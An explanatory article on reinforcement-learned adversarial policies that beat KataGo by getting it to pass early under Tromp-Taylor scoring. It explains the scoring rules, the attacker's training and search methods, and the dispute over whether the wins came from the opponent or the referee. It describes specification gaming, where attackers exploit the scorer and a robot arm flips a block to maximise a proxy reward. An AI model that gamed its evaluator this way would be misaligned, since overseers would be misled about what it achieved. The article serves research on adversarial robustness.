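# Reinforcement-learned attackers that game the referee instead of the opponent

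## Who are the attacker, the opponent and the referee in an adversarial test?

Adversarial testing is the deliberate search for situations in which a computer system fails. Human testers can do the searching, or a second program can learn by trial and error how to make the system fail. Training that program requires a judgment of whether each attempt succeeded, and because there are so many attempts, an automatic referee usually does the judging. A reported success can therefore come from a weakness in the system under test or from a mistake by the referee.

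The best-known dispute over the source of an attacker's wins comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program won all but one of 1,048 games against a KataGo network that plays at roughly professional level, yet one of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it overwhelmingly. When the program wins, it holds a small corner at the end of the game, while KataGo surrounds most of the rest of the board, with some of the attacking program's weak stones scattered inside. Human players would ordinarily count that as a large win for KataGo, but the referee in the experiment, a piece of software, counted it as a loss.

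The novice beats the program, the program beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice. Wang and colleagues were looking for this pattern, and they would have hesitated to call their program an attack if it had beaten KataGo by being better at Go. The pattern shows that the program is a poor player with one very effective trick, but not whether the trick works on KataGo or on the referee. A program that had learned only how to obtain mistaken rulings would also lose to the novice, once the novice played on and captured the scattered stones.

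### The three roles

The attacker is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it learns to defeat a fixed system. The opponent is that fixed system, the one under test. The referee, or scorer, is the procedure that decides who won. Papers on Go call the attacker the "adversary" and the opponent the "victim", and papers on language models often call the opponent the "target". In Go, the referee is a routine that counts the board. In a test of a chatbot, it may be another language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the chatbot misbehaved.

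The scorer stands in for the people who designed the test, who have some idea of what should count as a win. The intended verdict is the ruling they would give after inspecting an outcome in full. They can rarely give it during training. The attacker that beat KataGo, for example, played about 92,000 games while it learned, far more than anyone would review by hand.

### Reward, and an opponent that does not learn

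Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The program acts, receives a number, and adjusts its policy so that actions which led to high numbers become more likely. Nobody has to show it a good move. Formally, it seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In contests the reward often arrives only at the end. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, whose method Wang and colleagues later adapted to Go, gave their attackers a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie. Leaving the discount aside, the best policy under such a reward is the one with the highest probability that the scorer declares it the winner. The intended verdict appears nowhere in the sum.

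The opponent's weights (the numbers set by training) stay frozen during the test, partly for realism. Developers commonly release models with fixed weights, and in safety-critical work, as Gleave and colleagues point out, it is standard practice to validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing also makes the problem easier. If both players learned, each would have to adapt to the other's changing behaviour. When the opponent is fixed, its replies become part of the attacker's environment. The attacker acts, the opponent draws its action from an unchanging policy, and the rules of the game produce the next situation. This is effectively a one-player game for the attacker, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The attacker does not need to see the opponent's weights, and it can make as many attempts as its trainers can pay for. Because the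 opponent never learns from a defeat, it will keep losing in the same way.

Gleave and colleagues tried this on simulated robots. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time. The attacker won 86% of the time without ever standing up, by falling to the ground in a contorted heap. When the researchers replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical position, the runner won 99% of the time, so the attacker had been winning by disturbing what the runner observed, not by physically blocking its path. A person watching would still give the same ruling as the simulator, because the runner did not cross the line. Strange play alone is therefore poor evidence that a scorer has made a mistake.

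Another of the robot contests shows how the wording of a win condition can change what an attacker learns. Two humanoids wrestle, and a player wins by staying on its feet after its opponent has fallen. Under the game's original rules, the match was a tie if a player fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues removed that rule, which allowed an attacker to win without contact. Under the original rules, an attacker that made its opponent fall without touching it would have received the same negative reward as a loser, so training would have steered it away from that strategy.

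### The game of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones don't move once placed, but a connected group is captured and removed when enemy stones fill the last empty point next to it. The aim is to control more of the board than the other player. Empty points that only one side's stones enclose are that side's territory. Under area scoring, as course notes from the University of Alberta define it, a player's score is the number of points her stones occupy plus the empty points that reach only her colour. White also receives komi, a bonus for moving second, which was 6.5 points in the games against KataGo. The half point rules out a draw.

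A player may pass instead of placing a stone. Passing early in the game wastes a turn, but near the end it is sensible because no remaining move would gain anything. Two passes in a row end the game.

Human Go players usually stop before they have captured everything they could. If a single black stone sits deep inside a region that White surrounds, White can capture it whenever she likes, but doing so would be tedious, so she leaves it there. Under the American Go Association's rules, after two passes the players must try to agree on the status of every group. They remove the stones they agree are dead, meaning those that could not avoid capture if play went on, and then count. If they cannot agree, Wang and colleagues note, they either resume play until the situation is clear or ask a human referee to decide. A player who has passed too soon can therefore usually still argue the point or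 play it out. Software that scores a game as soon as the second pass arrives skips this agreement, so its rules must deal with the leftover stones in some other way.

### What KataGo does before it moves

David Wu, KataGo's creator, described the program in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). KataGo learned by playing against itself, and at its centre is a neural network with two outputs that matter here. The policy network gives a probability to each possible next move, passing included. The value network estimates the probability of winning from the current position. (Strictly speaking, these are two "heads" of a single network.)

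In normal use, KataGo searches before each move, building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The search favours branches with good value estimates, and moves that the policy network rates highly but that have been explored little so far. KataGo then tends to play the move it explored most. The number of positions it searches before each move is called its number of visits. Without search, KataGo chooses moves directly from the policy network's output, without checking how the other side could reply.

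KataGo's strength depends heavily on visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is about as good as a weak professional without search and superhuman beyond 128 visits. The estimate for play without search is rough because it rests on a long chain of comparisons between programs, but the ranking of similar KataGo bots on an online Go server suggests a broadly similar level, about that of a top-100 European player. The passing trick beat the version without search. In every game in a sample of 250, the value network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after its last stone. KataGo then passed in 247 of those games, and the scorer counted all 247 as losses for KataGo.

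### When the scorer and the designers would rule differently

The scorer's ruling and the intended verdict can combine in four ways.

| | Intended verdict: the attacker won | Intended verdict: the attacker did not win |
|---|---|---|
| **Scorer: the attacker won** | True win | False win |
| **Scorer: the attacker did not win** | Missed win | True loss |

A false win is one that counts under the scorer but not under the intended verdict, and a missed win is the reverse. The fallen blocker's victories over the runner are true wins. The wrestler's untouched fall would be a missed win under the older rule if the designers, on reflection, would have wanted to count it. Missed wins are easy to overlook because the attacker gets no reward for them, so training steers it toward other behavior.

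The reward depends only on the scorer's ruling, so training pushes the attacker towards the top row of the table without favouring either cell in it. A win rate doesn't separate the two cells either. The 1,047 wins against KataGo are a total for the top row, and that total alone doesn't show how many fall in each cell. The table also doesn't show what caused an outcome. An opponent can blunder badly and still deserve to win by the intended verdict, so a false win does not prove that the opponent played well.

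False wins are a kind of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its designers wanted. In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over instead. An attacker meets the letter of its objective when the scorer rules that it has won.

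All of this assumes that there is an intended verdict to compare with, and in the Go case people disagree about what it is. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, several Go players objected that any human would score the final positions as wins for KataGo. One of the researchers replied that the attacker does win on a technicality, but that KataGo's training had covered it. One critic had blamed a mismatch between the training rules and the test rules, but withdrew that claim after checking the definitions. The *Pass attack* page on the project's own website says KataGo is "in a way" right to expect a win, since it could easily capture most of the stray stones.

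Whether the attacker's wins are true or false depends on whose ruling is the standard. Wang and colleagues, who designed the test, inspected the games and still counted them as true wins because KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. The same games are false wins if the standard is how Go players would rule over a real board.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained a new attacker, which learned to win by capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. These are true wins by either standard, because software and human players score a captured group in the same way. KataGo's developers have since added such positions to its training, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, found that newly trained attackers could still beat the resulting networks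 with ring captures.

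## How can one final position be a win under computer rules and a loss under human rules?

Human and computer scoring give the same winner if both sides keep playing until no dead stones are left on the board. They can differ if the game stops sooner, because people remove dead stones before counting, while the software that scored the attack on KataGo usually leaves them on. A dead stone is worth only one point, but the stray stones in these games mattered far more because they affected which player got the empty points around them.

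### Tromp-Taylor scoring

The scorer used a variant of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a form of area scoring that John Tromp and Bill Taylor set out in *The game of Go*. A player scores her stones on the board plus the empty points that reach only her colour. An empty point reaches a colour if one can move from it to a stone of that colour horizontally or vertically through empty points only. An empty point that reaches both colours counts for neither player.

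All the points in a connected empty region reach the same colours, so the region counts as a whole or not at all. Suppose White's stones wall off 20 empty points, which score 20 for White. If Black puts one stone in the middle and the other 19 points stay connected, each of them reaches both the white wall and the black stone. White then scores nothing for the region and Black scores one for the stone, even if White could capture it at any time. But if a row of white stones divided the area into two parts, the empty points in the part without the black stone would still count for White.

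This calculation is easy to program because it doesn't depend on what either player could do next. In his notes on the rules, Taylor writes that the ten lines contain what a computer or a game theorist needs, while a separate list of comments deals with what concerns live players, for reasons such as convenience and impatience. One of these comments is an optional amendment for dead stones. After two passes in a row, the players may end the game by agreeing which stones to remove, and the game ends with the board as it stands only after four passes in a row. The scorer in the attack did not use this amendment and counted the board after the second pass.

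### How people settle the same board

Under the American Go Association's rules (1991), only live stones count, so a dead stone cannot spoil the territory around it. When players resume a disputed game, the opponent of whoever passed last moves first. In the attack games, KataGo passed first and the attacker second, so KataGo would have moved first and could have started capturing.

If both players pass again and still disagree, every stone left on the board counts as alive. The association's ruling would then match the Tromp-Taylor ruling, and a human player who refused to capture the stray stones would lose as KataGo did. The official commentary accepts this consequence and leaves it to the player whom the count would hurt to resume play. Human players are protected because an opponent who wants to treat the stray stones as alive has to dispute their status before the count, while there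 is still time to capture them.

Online servers follow a similar routine. On the Go server KGS, both players pass, click on the dead stones and press "Done", according to KGS's *Playing Games*. The software then announces the score. If the players have left borders unfinished, the software cannot work them out and may give a huge area to the wrong side. If that happens, the players undo their passes and continue.

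The procedure for settling a dispute depends on the rule set. KGS's *Supported Rule Sets* tells players under Chinese rules, which use area scoring, to undo and play the situation out. Under Japanese rules, they must accept the judgement of a neutral third player. Japanese scoring counts surrounded empty points and captures, but not a player's own stones on the board. A player can therefore lose points by playing inside their own territory, which makes playing on a less neutral way to settle a dispute.

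In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on another Go server's forum, the original poster suggested that the territory in one of the attack's games was impossible to count and asked whether people might use the trick to inflate their rankings. The first person to reply said that all the borders were sealed and that White, KataGo's side, had won. Another player pointed out that every rule set on that server includes a phase for removing dead stones.

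### Why matches between programs skip the agreement

Two people can usually agree on which stones are dead because they can see which ones cannot be saved. Software has no equally simple test, since whether a stone is dead depends on how the rest of the game would go. The scorer could ask each program which stones are dead, but the result would depend on the programs' assessments as well as on the board, and a program that learns only from wins might learn to give false answers. It is simpler to make the players capture whatever they want removed. Beginners follow this convention when they practise against a computer and have to capture stones that obviously cannot live, as KGS's *Go Tutorial* explains.

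Organisers of tournaments for Go programs have tried to combine the two approaches. Under the rules in *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS*, each program sends a list of dead stones after two passes. If the lists differ, the programs play on in a clean-up phase, and after two more passes the server treats everything left on the board as alive. Programs that do not support this protocol may still enter, but the organisers warn that such programs may lose games they have won, because the server may count their opponents' dead stones as alive.

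A mismatch can also cause problems for a program that relies on computer rules when the server does not. Programmers ran into this long before anyone trained an attacker against KataGo. The *Bug List* (2010) for the Go program Fuego records that the program might pass during the clean-up phase because it was ahead on a Tromp-Taylor count, while KGS would request a list of dead stones again instead of using that count.

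KataGo's rulebook (2021), which is designed partly to let programs play competitive matches without outside adjudication, has a fuller solution for one family of rules. In its version of Japanese scoring, two clean-up phases follow the passes that end normal play. Each move in the second phase earns a point in compensation, so a player can capture dead stones without losing territory. Area scoring, which the attack games used, has no clean-up phase. Under it, a player can capture dead stones before passing without losing points, because a stone placed in one's own territory is worth as much as the empty point it fills.

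### What KataGo's modification removes

Capturing every dead stone takes many moves, and a program that learns from millions of games against itself would use a lot of computing time on them. KataGo's rules therefore include an option that shortens these games. Before the count, the software removes each player's stones from the other player's pass-alive territory. It also ends the game as soon as every point belongs to a pass-alive group or to pass-alive territory. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu calls the change a "minor optimization". The modified Tromp-Taylor rules that Wang and colleagues used to score their games have this option switched on.

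A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn. In 1976, D. B. Benson published a method for finding such groups without trying every sequence of moves, which would be hopeless on a large board. The program finds White's pass-alive groups as follows.

1. List every connected group of white stones, and every region that white stones enclose. A region here is a connected set of points with no white stone on it, though it may contain black stones.
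2. Call a region vital to a white group if every empty point in the region is next to that group.
3. Cross out every group with fewer than two vital regions.
4. Cross out every region that has a crossed-out group on its border.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The groups that remain are pass-alive.

Two vital regions are enough because of the rule against self-capture. To take the group, Black must fill every empty point next to it. The stone that fills the last empty point of one vital region leaves Black's stones there with no empty neighbour, so the move is legal only if it captures something. It captures nothing while the other region still has an empty point. Black therefore cannot finish filling either region first. (Some rule sets allow self-capture, and the method then needs a small adjustment.)

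Pass-alive territory also requires every white group on the region's border to be pass-alive, and at most one point in the region may lack a neighbouring stone from those groups. If two points had no neighbouring white stones, Black might be able to turn them into eyes, which are empty points surrounded by a single group, and a group with two separate eyes is safe from capture.

These tests are much stricter than the ordinary notion of a living group. Players call a group alive if its owner can always make two eyes, even when the opponent moves first, as a contributor to another forum discussion, *Mathematical definition of an eye*, points out. The owner may still have to answer an enemy move to keep the group alive. Benson's method assumes the owner never answers, so a group that any strong player would consider settled can fail it.

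KataGo's groups did not meet the pass-alive condition in the published games. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, explained one example in a Reddit thread about *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. Black could capture all of White's stones if White played badly enough, for instance by letting Black surround them. White's area therefore did not count as pass-alive, and the software left the stray black stones on the board. A large, open area would probably fail the territory condition too, even if the stones around it could not be captured, because many of its points would have no white stone beside them.

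Kellin Pelrine, later a co-author of the paper, then pointed out in the thread that Black's corner was not pass-alive either, and asked whether White should win on komi if neither side formally owned anything. Gleave agreed about the corner but replied that it counted for Black anyway, because there were no white stones in it. The pass-alive test only determines which stones the software removes before the count. The software then awards empty points by reach, and those in Black's corner reached only Black. A single white stone there, even one that people would consider dead, would have cost Black that territory and, by Gleave's account, the game.

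### A worked example

A constructed position on a 19 by 19 board shows how large the difference can be. Black, the attacker, holds a corner of 100 points, counting both its stones and the empty points they enclose. White surrounds the remaining 261 points, which consist of 70 white stones, 15 dead black stones and 176 empty points. All 176 empty points reach both colours. White's area is not pass-alive, so KataGo's modification removes nothing. Komi is 6.5.

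| | Board as it stands | After removing the dead stones |
|---|---|---|
| Black's corner | 100 | 100 |
| Black's stray stones | 15 | 0 |
| **Black's total** | **115** | **100** |
| White's stones | 70 | 70 |
| White's empty points | 0 | 191 |
| Komi | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| **White's total** | **76.5** | **267.5** |

Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, Black wins by 38.5 points. After the players remove Black's 15 dead stones, White wins by 167.5. Only 15 points of this 206-point shift come from Black losing its score for the stones. The other 191 come from empty points that now count for White, including the 15 where the stones stood.

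Gleave's remark about a single white stone also applies to this board. Suppose Black's corner consists of 40 stones around 60 connected empty points. If White had a stone on one of those points, and the corner was not pass-alive, the other 59 would count for neither player. Black would have 55 points, 40 in the corner and 15 outside it, against 77.5 for White.

Now suppose that instead of passing, White spends m moves capturing all 15 stray stones, while Black passes every time. White then has 70 + m stones and 191 − m empty points. These add up to 261, so with komi her score is 267.5 however many moves she needed. Black has 100. Tromp-Taylor scoring now gives the same result that people would have reached by agreement, because no dead stones are left to agree about. Black could throw in more stones instead of passing, but if White's area is secure, she can capture those too, and the final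 score is the same.

White would take the lead well before the last capture. Even with all 15 black stones still on the board, 39 more white stones anywhere in her area would give her 115.5 points against Black's 115. She could take the lead sooner by walling off part of the area from the black stones, since the empty points behind the wall would immediately count for her.

This assumes that the black stones are dead and that White can prove it, but the published games were not always so clear. Pelrine found positions where two black moves in a row would have captured something and changed which groups a human player would call alive. KataGo had time to answer a single move in those positions, but it could not have ignored the attacker indefinitely.

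The games that KataGo played to the end support the human ruling. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until all its remaining legal moves lay inside its own pass-alive territory, and the same attacker then lost all 1,000 games. By the time KataGo could pass, its territory met Benson's strict standard, and the scorer would have removed any black stones still inside it. According to the researchers' *Pass attack* page, a version of KataGo that searches eight positions per move and has no ban on passing usually lost to the attacker by passing too soon, but won when it played to the end and filled most of the board.

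## How did the attacker learn to make KataGo pass?

Wang and colleagues started the attacker from random weights, had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, and adjusted it according to which side won, without programming in the idea that KataGo might pass too early. They call this attacker the pass-adversary to distinguish it from the cyclic-adversary, a later attacker that captures ring-shaped groups. Gleave, posting in the Reddit thread as ARGleave, described the attacker as a fork (a modified copy of the code) of KataGo and added that the researchers had not changed the scoring rules.

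### Training on one side's moves

In self-play, one network chooses the moves for both sides and learns from both. Wang and colleagues replaced this with what they call victim-play. The attacker plays one side, the frozen KataGo network plays the other, and the attacker learns only from positions where it was its turn. The researchers left out KataGo's turns because training on them would have taught the attacker to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

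The attacker's network has the same two main outputs as KataGo's, a policy and a value. Training pushes the policy towards the moves the search explored most, and the value towards the eventual result of the game. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, the network learns to choose those better moves directly, and the next search starts from better guesses. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi, learned the same way.

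In these games, the attacker's network had 6 blocks of layers, while the strongest KataGo networks it faced had 40. But the attacker searched 600 positions before each move, and KataGo searched none. About a third of the games used a full 19 by 19 board, and the rest used smaller ones, down to 7 by 7. The attacker could also run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but it could not see the weights. The researchers call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has it.

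### Where the scorer's ruling enters the search

A program that searches has to predict its opponent's replies. KataGo uses its own network for this, which makes sense in self-play because the opponent is also KataGo. If the attacker did the same, it would prepare for the moves that it would make itself in KataGo's place. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a modified search, A-MCTS-S (adversarial Monte Carlo tree search with sampling), which draws KataGo's replies at random from KataGo's policy network. If that network gives passing a 30% probability in some position, KataGo passes there in about 30% of the lines that the search tries. This is a perfect model of the real KataGo when it plays without search.

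On its own turns, the search follows the move with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here x is the current position and c is the position after the candidate move. V(c) is the average value of the positions explored from c onwards, π(c) is the probability that the attacker's policy network gives the move, S is the number of positions explored from a given position onwards, and α is a constant. As in KataGo's own search, the first term rewards moves with good results so far, and the second rewards promising moves that the search has explored little.

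A-MCTS-S differs from the ordinary search in that V and S exclude positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game is already over. If KataGo passes and the attacker passes in reply, the game ends at a position where it would have been KataGo's turn. Without the exception for finished games, the search would leave out the outcome that the attacker exploits.

The search also uses the network's estimate to value an unfinished position, but for a finished game it takes the result from the game simulator, which applies the scoring rules. Each time the search returns to that ending, it adds another copy to the tree, so the simulator's result gains weight in the average.

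Suppose the attacker is choosing between a stray stone in KataGo's area and a solid move in its own corner. Its search averages the values of 100 positions after each move, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0. After the stray stone, 60 of these are games that ended in two passes and were scored as wins for the attacker, and the other 40 average 0.1, so the stray stone is worth 0.64. After the corner move, KataGo passes less often, and only 10 of the positions are such wins. If the other 90 also average 0.1, the corner move is worth 0.19. The search therefore favours the stray stone, even though KataGo could capture it, and the attacker's policy network learns to play stones like it.

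The same scoring software used in the attacker's search also determined the result of each finished training game. The attacker's value network learned to predict these results, and the researchers used the win rate to decide when the attacker was ready for a stronger version of KataGo.

### From random moves to the passing trick

Wang and colleagues started the attacker from random weights for two reasons. They had ruled out access to KataGo's weights, so they could not begin with a copy, and they thought a random start would encourage the attacker to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger Go player. But a random network should lose almost every game against a strong one, which leaves it very little reward to learn from.

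The researchers eased this problem in two ways. Under KataGo's training method, the network learns to predict several things besides the winner, such as the other side's next move and who will own each point, so the attacker could learn something about the game from its defeats. The researchers also used a curriculum of six checkpoints, which are saved copies of KataGo's network that its developers published from different stages of its training. The attacker faced them in order of strength (numbers 127, 200, 300, 400, 469 and 505), moving on whenever its win rate passed 50%. Checkpoint 505, which the researchers call Latest, was the strongest network with a reliable rating. KataGo played without search at every stage.

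The first of these opponents, checkpoint 127 without search, was much easier to beat than its playing strength suggests. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random legal moves, except that it passes if KataGo has just passed and a second pass would win. The checkpoint lost every game to this program. When the researchers barred it from passing early, it no longer lost to random moves, so its defeats must have depended on its passes.

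An untrained network plays more or less at random, and that was enough to make checkpoint 127 pass in a losing position, which probably explains how the attacker got started. The attacker didn't need a trained network to exploit the pass either. With 600 visits, its search would very likely try passing in reply and find that this ended the game and was scored as a win. The attacker could therefore have been rewarded for the passing trick from its earliest games, well before it had learned much Go.

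Later stages adapted the trick to stronger checkpoints, and the attacker became more specialised. For much of training it won more than 90% of its games against both checkpoint 127 and Latest, but its win rate against checkpoint 127 eventually fell to about 22%, which was worse than playing random moves. The researchers also trained a separate attacker against checkpoint 127. It did better against that checkpoint than against Latest, while the attacker trained against Latest showed the opposite pattern. They concluded that different checkpoints have their own weaknesses.

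### Cost and result

Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days, the computing one Nvidia V100 chip does in 20.4 days. Wang and colleagues put this at 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, which implies about 15,700 GPU-days for KataGo. The first version of the paper gave 0.3%, which matches the ratio of training steps, about 34 million for the attacker and nearly 12 billion for Latest. The researchers tracked compute partly to rule out a trivial kind of success, in which someone beats KataGo by training the same sort of program for longer.

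Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method was not a conceptual breakthrough. Finbarr Timbers and others had already adapted AlphaZero-style training so that the search used the opponent's policy. Wang and colleagues added the curriculum of checkpoints and a more compute-intensive search that also models the opponent's search. They regard the result as striking largely because the attack is so simple.

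The best version of the attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest without search. Its average winning margin kept growing even after it was winning nearly every game. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the attacker was still learning, although they had not set out to optimise the margin. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* described KataGo's objective as the probability of winning plus a very small bonus for the score difference. If the attacker's code kept that bonus, it could explain why the margin grew.

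### What KataGo's network expected

In the sample of 250 games, KataGo won only the three in which it did not pass, although its value network had predicted a nearly certain win in every game. Wang and colleagues also compared the margin the network predicted with the actual result.

After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 27.9. Passing would have been sensible with that lead, but KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86.26 points. The prediction was off by about 221 points on a board with 361 intersections.

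The attacker's far smaller value network forecast the same games almost perfectly. At the attacker's second-to-last move, the mean squared error (the average squared difference between forecast and result) was 49,742 for KataGo and 3.18 for the attacker. Their square roots give typical errors of about 223 points and 1.8 points. The attacker's network also estimated a 98.6% chance of winning, and the attacker won 98.8% of the games.

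The comparison is unequal because the attacker had trained on thousands of games of exactly this kind, but it does show that a neural network can learn to predict the scorer's ruling on these boards. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo predicted wrongly because the games looked so different from its self-play.

### Could a simpler attack have done the same?

The winning games look simple enough to copy. The attacker takes a corner, scatters some stones elsewhere, and waits for KataGo to pass. Wang and colleagues wrote several programs by hand to see how much of the attacker's success this strategy could explain. Besides the random program, one plays random moves along the outermost ring of free points, and another fills the edge in a counterclockwise spiral. A third copies its opponent's last move, mirrored across the board's diagonal. Like the random program, they all pass after KataGo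 does if that wins the game.

The edge program did best against Latest, winning 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search. None of the programs did well once KataGo searched four or more positions per move. They usually won because of White's komi, so they almost never won as Black. The trained attacker won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. Crude play could therefore sometimes make KataGo pass too early, but training made the attack far more reliable.

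The novice who had beaten the attacker also tried to copy its trick by hand, but could not make it work against KataGo with the settings used in the experiments. The same player did beat a KataGo bot on KGS, which ran checkpoint 469 without search, by 18.5 points under Tromp-Taylor scoring. That bot had "friendlyPassOk" switched on, which makes KataGo more likely to pass. The setting was off in all the training and evaluation games, so the attacker had a harder task than the novice had against the KGS bot. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker may be doing something subtler than is apparent from its games, perhaps through the exact pattern of its stones.

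### How a little search stops it

KataGo can discover by searching that a pass would lose the game. If it explores its own pass followed by the attacker's, it reaches the end of the game, which the simulator scores as a loss. With very few visits, it may explore only other lines. Wang, the paper's lead author, gave a similar explanation on LessWrong. He wrote that KataGo can recognise that passing gives the attacker a forced win, but that with little search it doesn't look far enough ahead to avoid this. More search, he wrote, solves the problem.

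Wang and colleagues report that the attacker, using 200 visits per move, won all 160 games in one sample against KataGo without search, but only 15.3% of its games when KataGo had 8 visits. Part of the drop came from the attacker's planning method, A-MCTS-S, which assumes KataGo plays directly from its policy network, without search. The attacker was therefore planning against a weaker player than the one it faced.

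The researchers therefore tried a second method, A-MCTS-R (R for recursive). Whenever the attacker's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it runs a complete KataGo search to predict the reply. With this better model of KataGo, the attacker won 87.8% of its games against KataGo with 8 visits. It won only 8% against 16 visits, and from 32 visits onwards it could not exploit KataGo with either method.

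The better model raises the number of network evaluations per move from 200 to roughly 900, because about half of the attacker's 200 visits fall on KataGo's turns and each of these now needs 8 evaluations instead of one. With the one-evaluation method, giving the attacker more visits barely changed its win rate against KataGo at 8 visits.

The researchers' *Pass attack* page likewise gives 8 visits per move as roughly the limit of what the attacker can exploit. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at that setting would rank among the top 750 players in the world, which is strong but well short of superhuman. The attacker failed at 32 visits, but it had trained only against KataGo without search. An attacker trained against KataGo with search might still be able to make it pass.

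### Why the early claims were stronger

The first reports described a much more powerful attack. In an early abstract of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, as the paper was then called, the researchers claimed a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be near-superhuman. In a workshop abstract under the same title, the figure was above 80%. Neither abstract gives the number of visits, but the first full version does. Its strongest result against KataGo at what the researchers then considered top human level was a 54% win rate, with KataGo using 64 visits.

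The table compares the win rates from that version with those in the final paper. The attacker used 200 visits except where stated, and a dash means the paper's text gives no figure.

| KataGo's visits | Attacker's search | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A-MCTS-S | – | 15.3% |
| 8 | A-MCTS-R | – | 87.8% |
| 16 | A-MCTS-R | – | 8% |
| 32 | A-MCTS-S | 80% | no exploitation |
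| 32 | A-MCTS-R | above 99% | no exploitation |
| 64 | A-MCTS-R | 49% | no exploitation |
| 64 | A-MCTS-S with 4,096 visits | 54% | – |

The two sets of results cannot both describe the same attacker playing the same KataGo under the same conditions. At 32 visits, the more compute-intensive search won almost every game in the earlier results but did not work in the later ones. Wang and colleagues do not explain the change where they present the later figures, and no other explanation has turned up.

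A weaker attacker is an unlikely cause, because in both versions the attacker had trained for about 34 million steps and won more than 99% of its games against KataGo without search. The hand-written programs' results changed too. The edge program won 55% of its games as White against KataGo with up to 4 visits in an intermediate draft, but no hand-written program did well at 4 visits in the final paper. These programs do not learn, so a change in how the researchers ran or measured KataGo's search could explain both shifts. This is a guess, and the researchers may also have altered the programs.

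David Wu, KataGo's creator, reportedly tried to reproduce the first results and only partly succeeded. He found that the attacker's positions made the policy network more inclined to pass when it played without search, but adding even a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes completely. The final figures are much closer to his finding than the original ones were, but the attacker still won most games at 8 visits when it modelled KataGo's search.

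In the final paper, Wang and colleagues report that Wu confirmed the vulnerability. This is consistent with his earlier result, because he had already reproduced the early pass without search, and the final paper also presents the cyclic-adversary, which beats KataGo even when KataGo searches heavily. His confirmation doesn't support the earlier claim that the passing trick works against near-superhuman play, and the researchers' later measurements are evidence against that claim.

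## Was the fault in KataGo's play or in the scoring?

Wu confirmed that KataGo's network, playing without search, passes in positions where a pass loses under the computer rules, but this did not settle whether the pass was a mistake. Many Go players who looked at the games thought that KataGo had won them and that the researchers had merely found a counting rule under which it lost. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One* (2022), one player wrote that the attacker had only beaten "the server, or the ruleset".

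The critics rarely set their argument out in full, but it seems to run as follows.

1. People would rule that KataGo won these games.
2. KataGo's developers built it to play by the rules that people use.
3. By those rules the pass was correct, because no further move would have improved KataGo's result.

They conclude that KataGo made no mistake and that only the scorer did.

### Would people give the games to KataGo?

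Human players would almost certainly have scored these games as wins for KataGo. A player in the Online Go Server (OGS) thread reported that the server's automatic scoring handled one of them without trouble under Chinese rules. The researchers don't claim otherwise.

But people would reach this ruling through a procedure that the attack games lacked. In a dispute, KataGo would get another chance to make the captures it had skipped, so the human ruling depends on what KataGo could still do. The computer count includes only what KataGo had done by the second pass.

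### Which rules did KataGo learn?

The claim that KataGo's developers built it for human rules is only partly right. According to Wang and colleagues, all the rule sets KataGo supports end with an automatic count, and none has the players discuss which stones are dead. During training, the software switched between area and territory scoring from game to game, varied the rules on repeated positions and self-capture, and drew komi from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. The network receives the rule settings as input, so a single network can in principle learn to play differently under each rule set.

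Only KataGo's territory scoring has the clean-up phases that bring it fairly close to human practice. One critic installed KataGo and found that even its Chinese rules setting did not remove dead stones. Wang told critics that KataGo would lose the paper's sample games under every area-scoring rule set it had ever supported.

KataGo has features for playing against people. It can predict which stones are dead and propose a list of them on a Go server. The "friendlyPassOk" setting encourages it to pass when hard-coded rules of thumb suggest that the game is nearly over. Wang and colleagues agree that these features seem a credible explanation for the early passes, but they ran KataGo without them. Most of their games used a command that runs KataGo against other KataGo programs and does not support such features. For the remaining games, they used a different interface, set to the same rules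 and with the human-like extensions disabled. ARGleave wrote on Reddit that the researchers had also disabled bonuses for passing when the score was close, and that this made KataGo harder to exploit.

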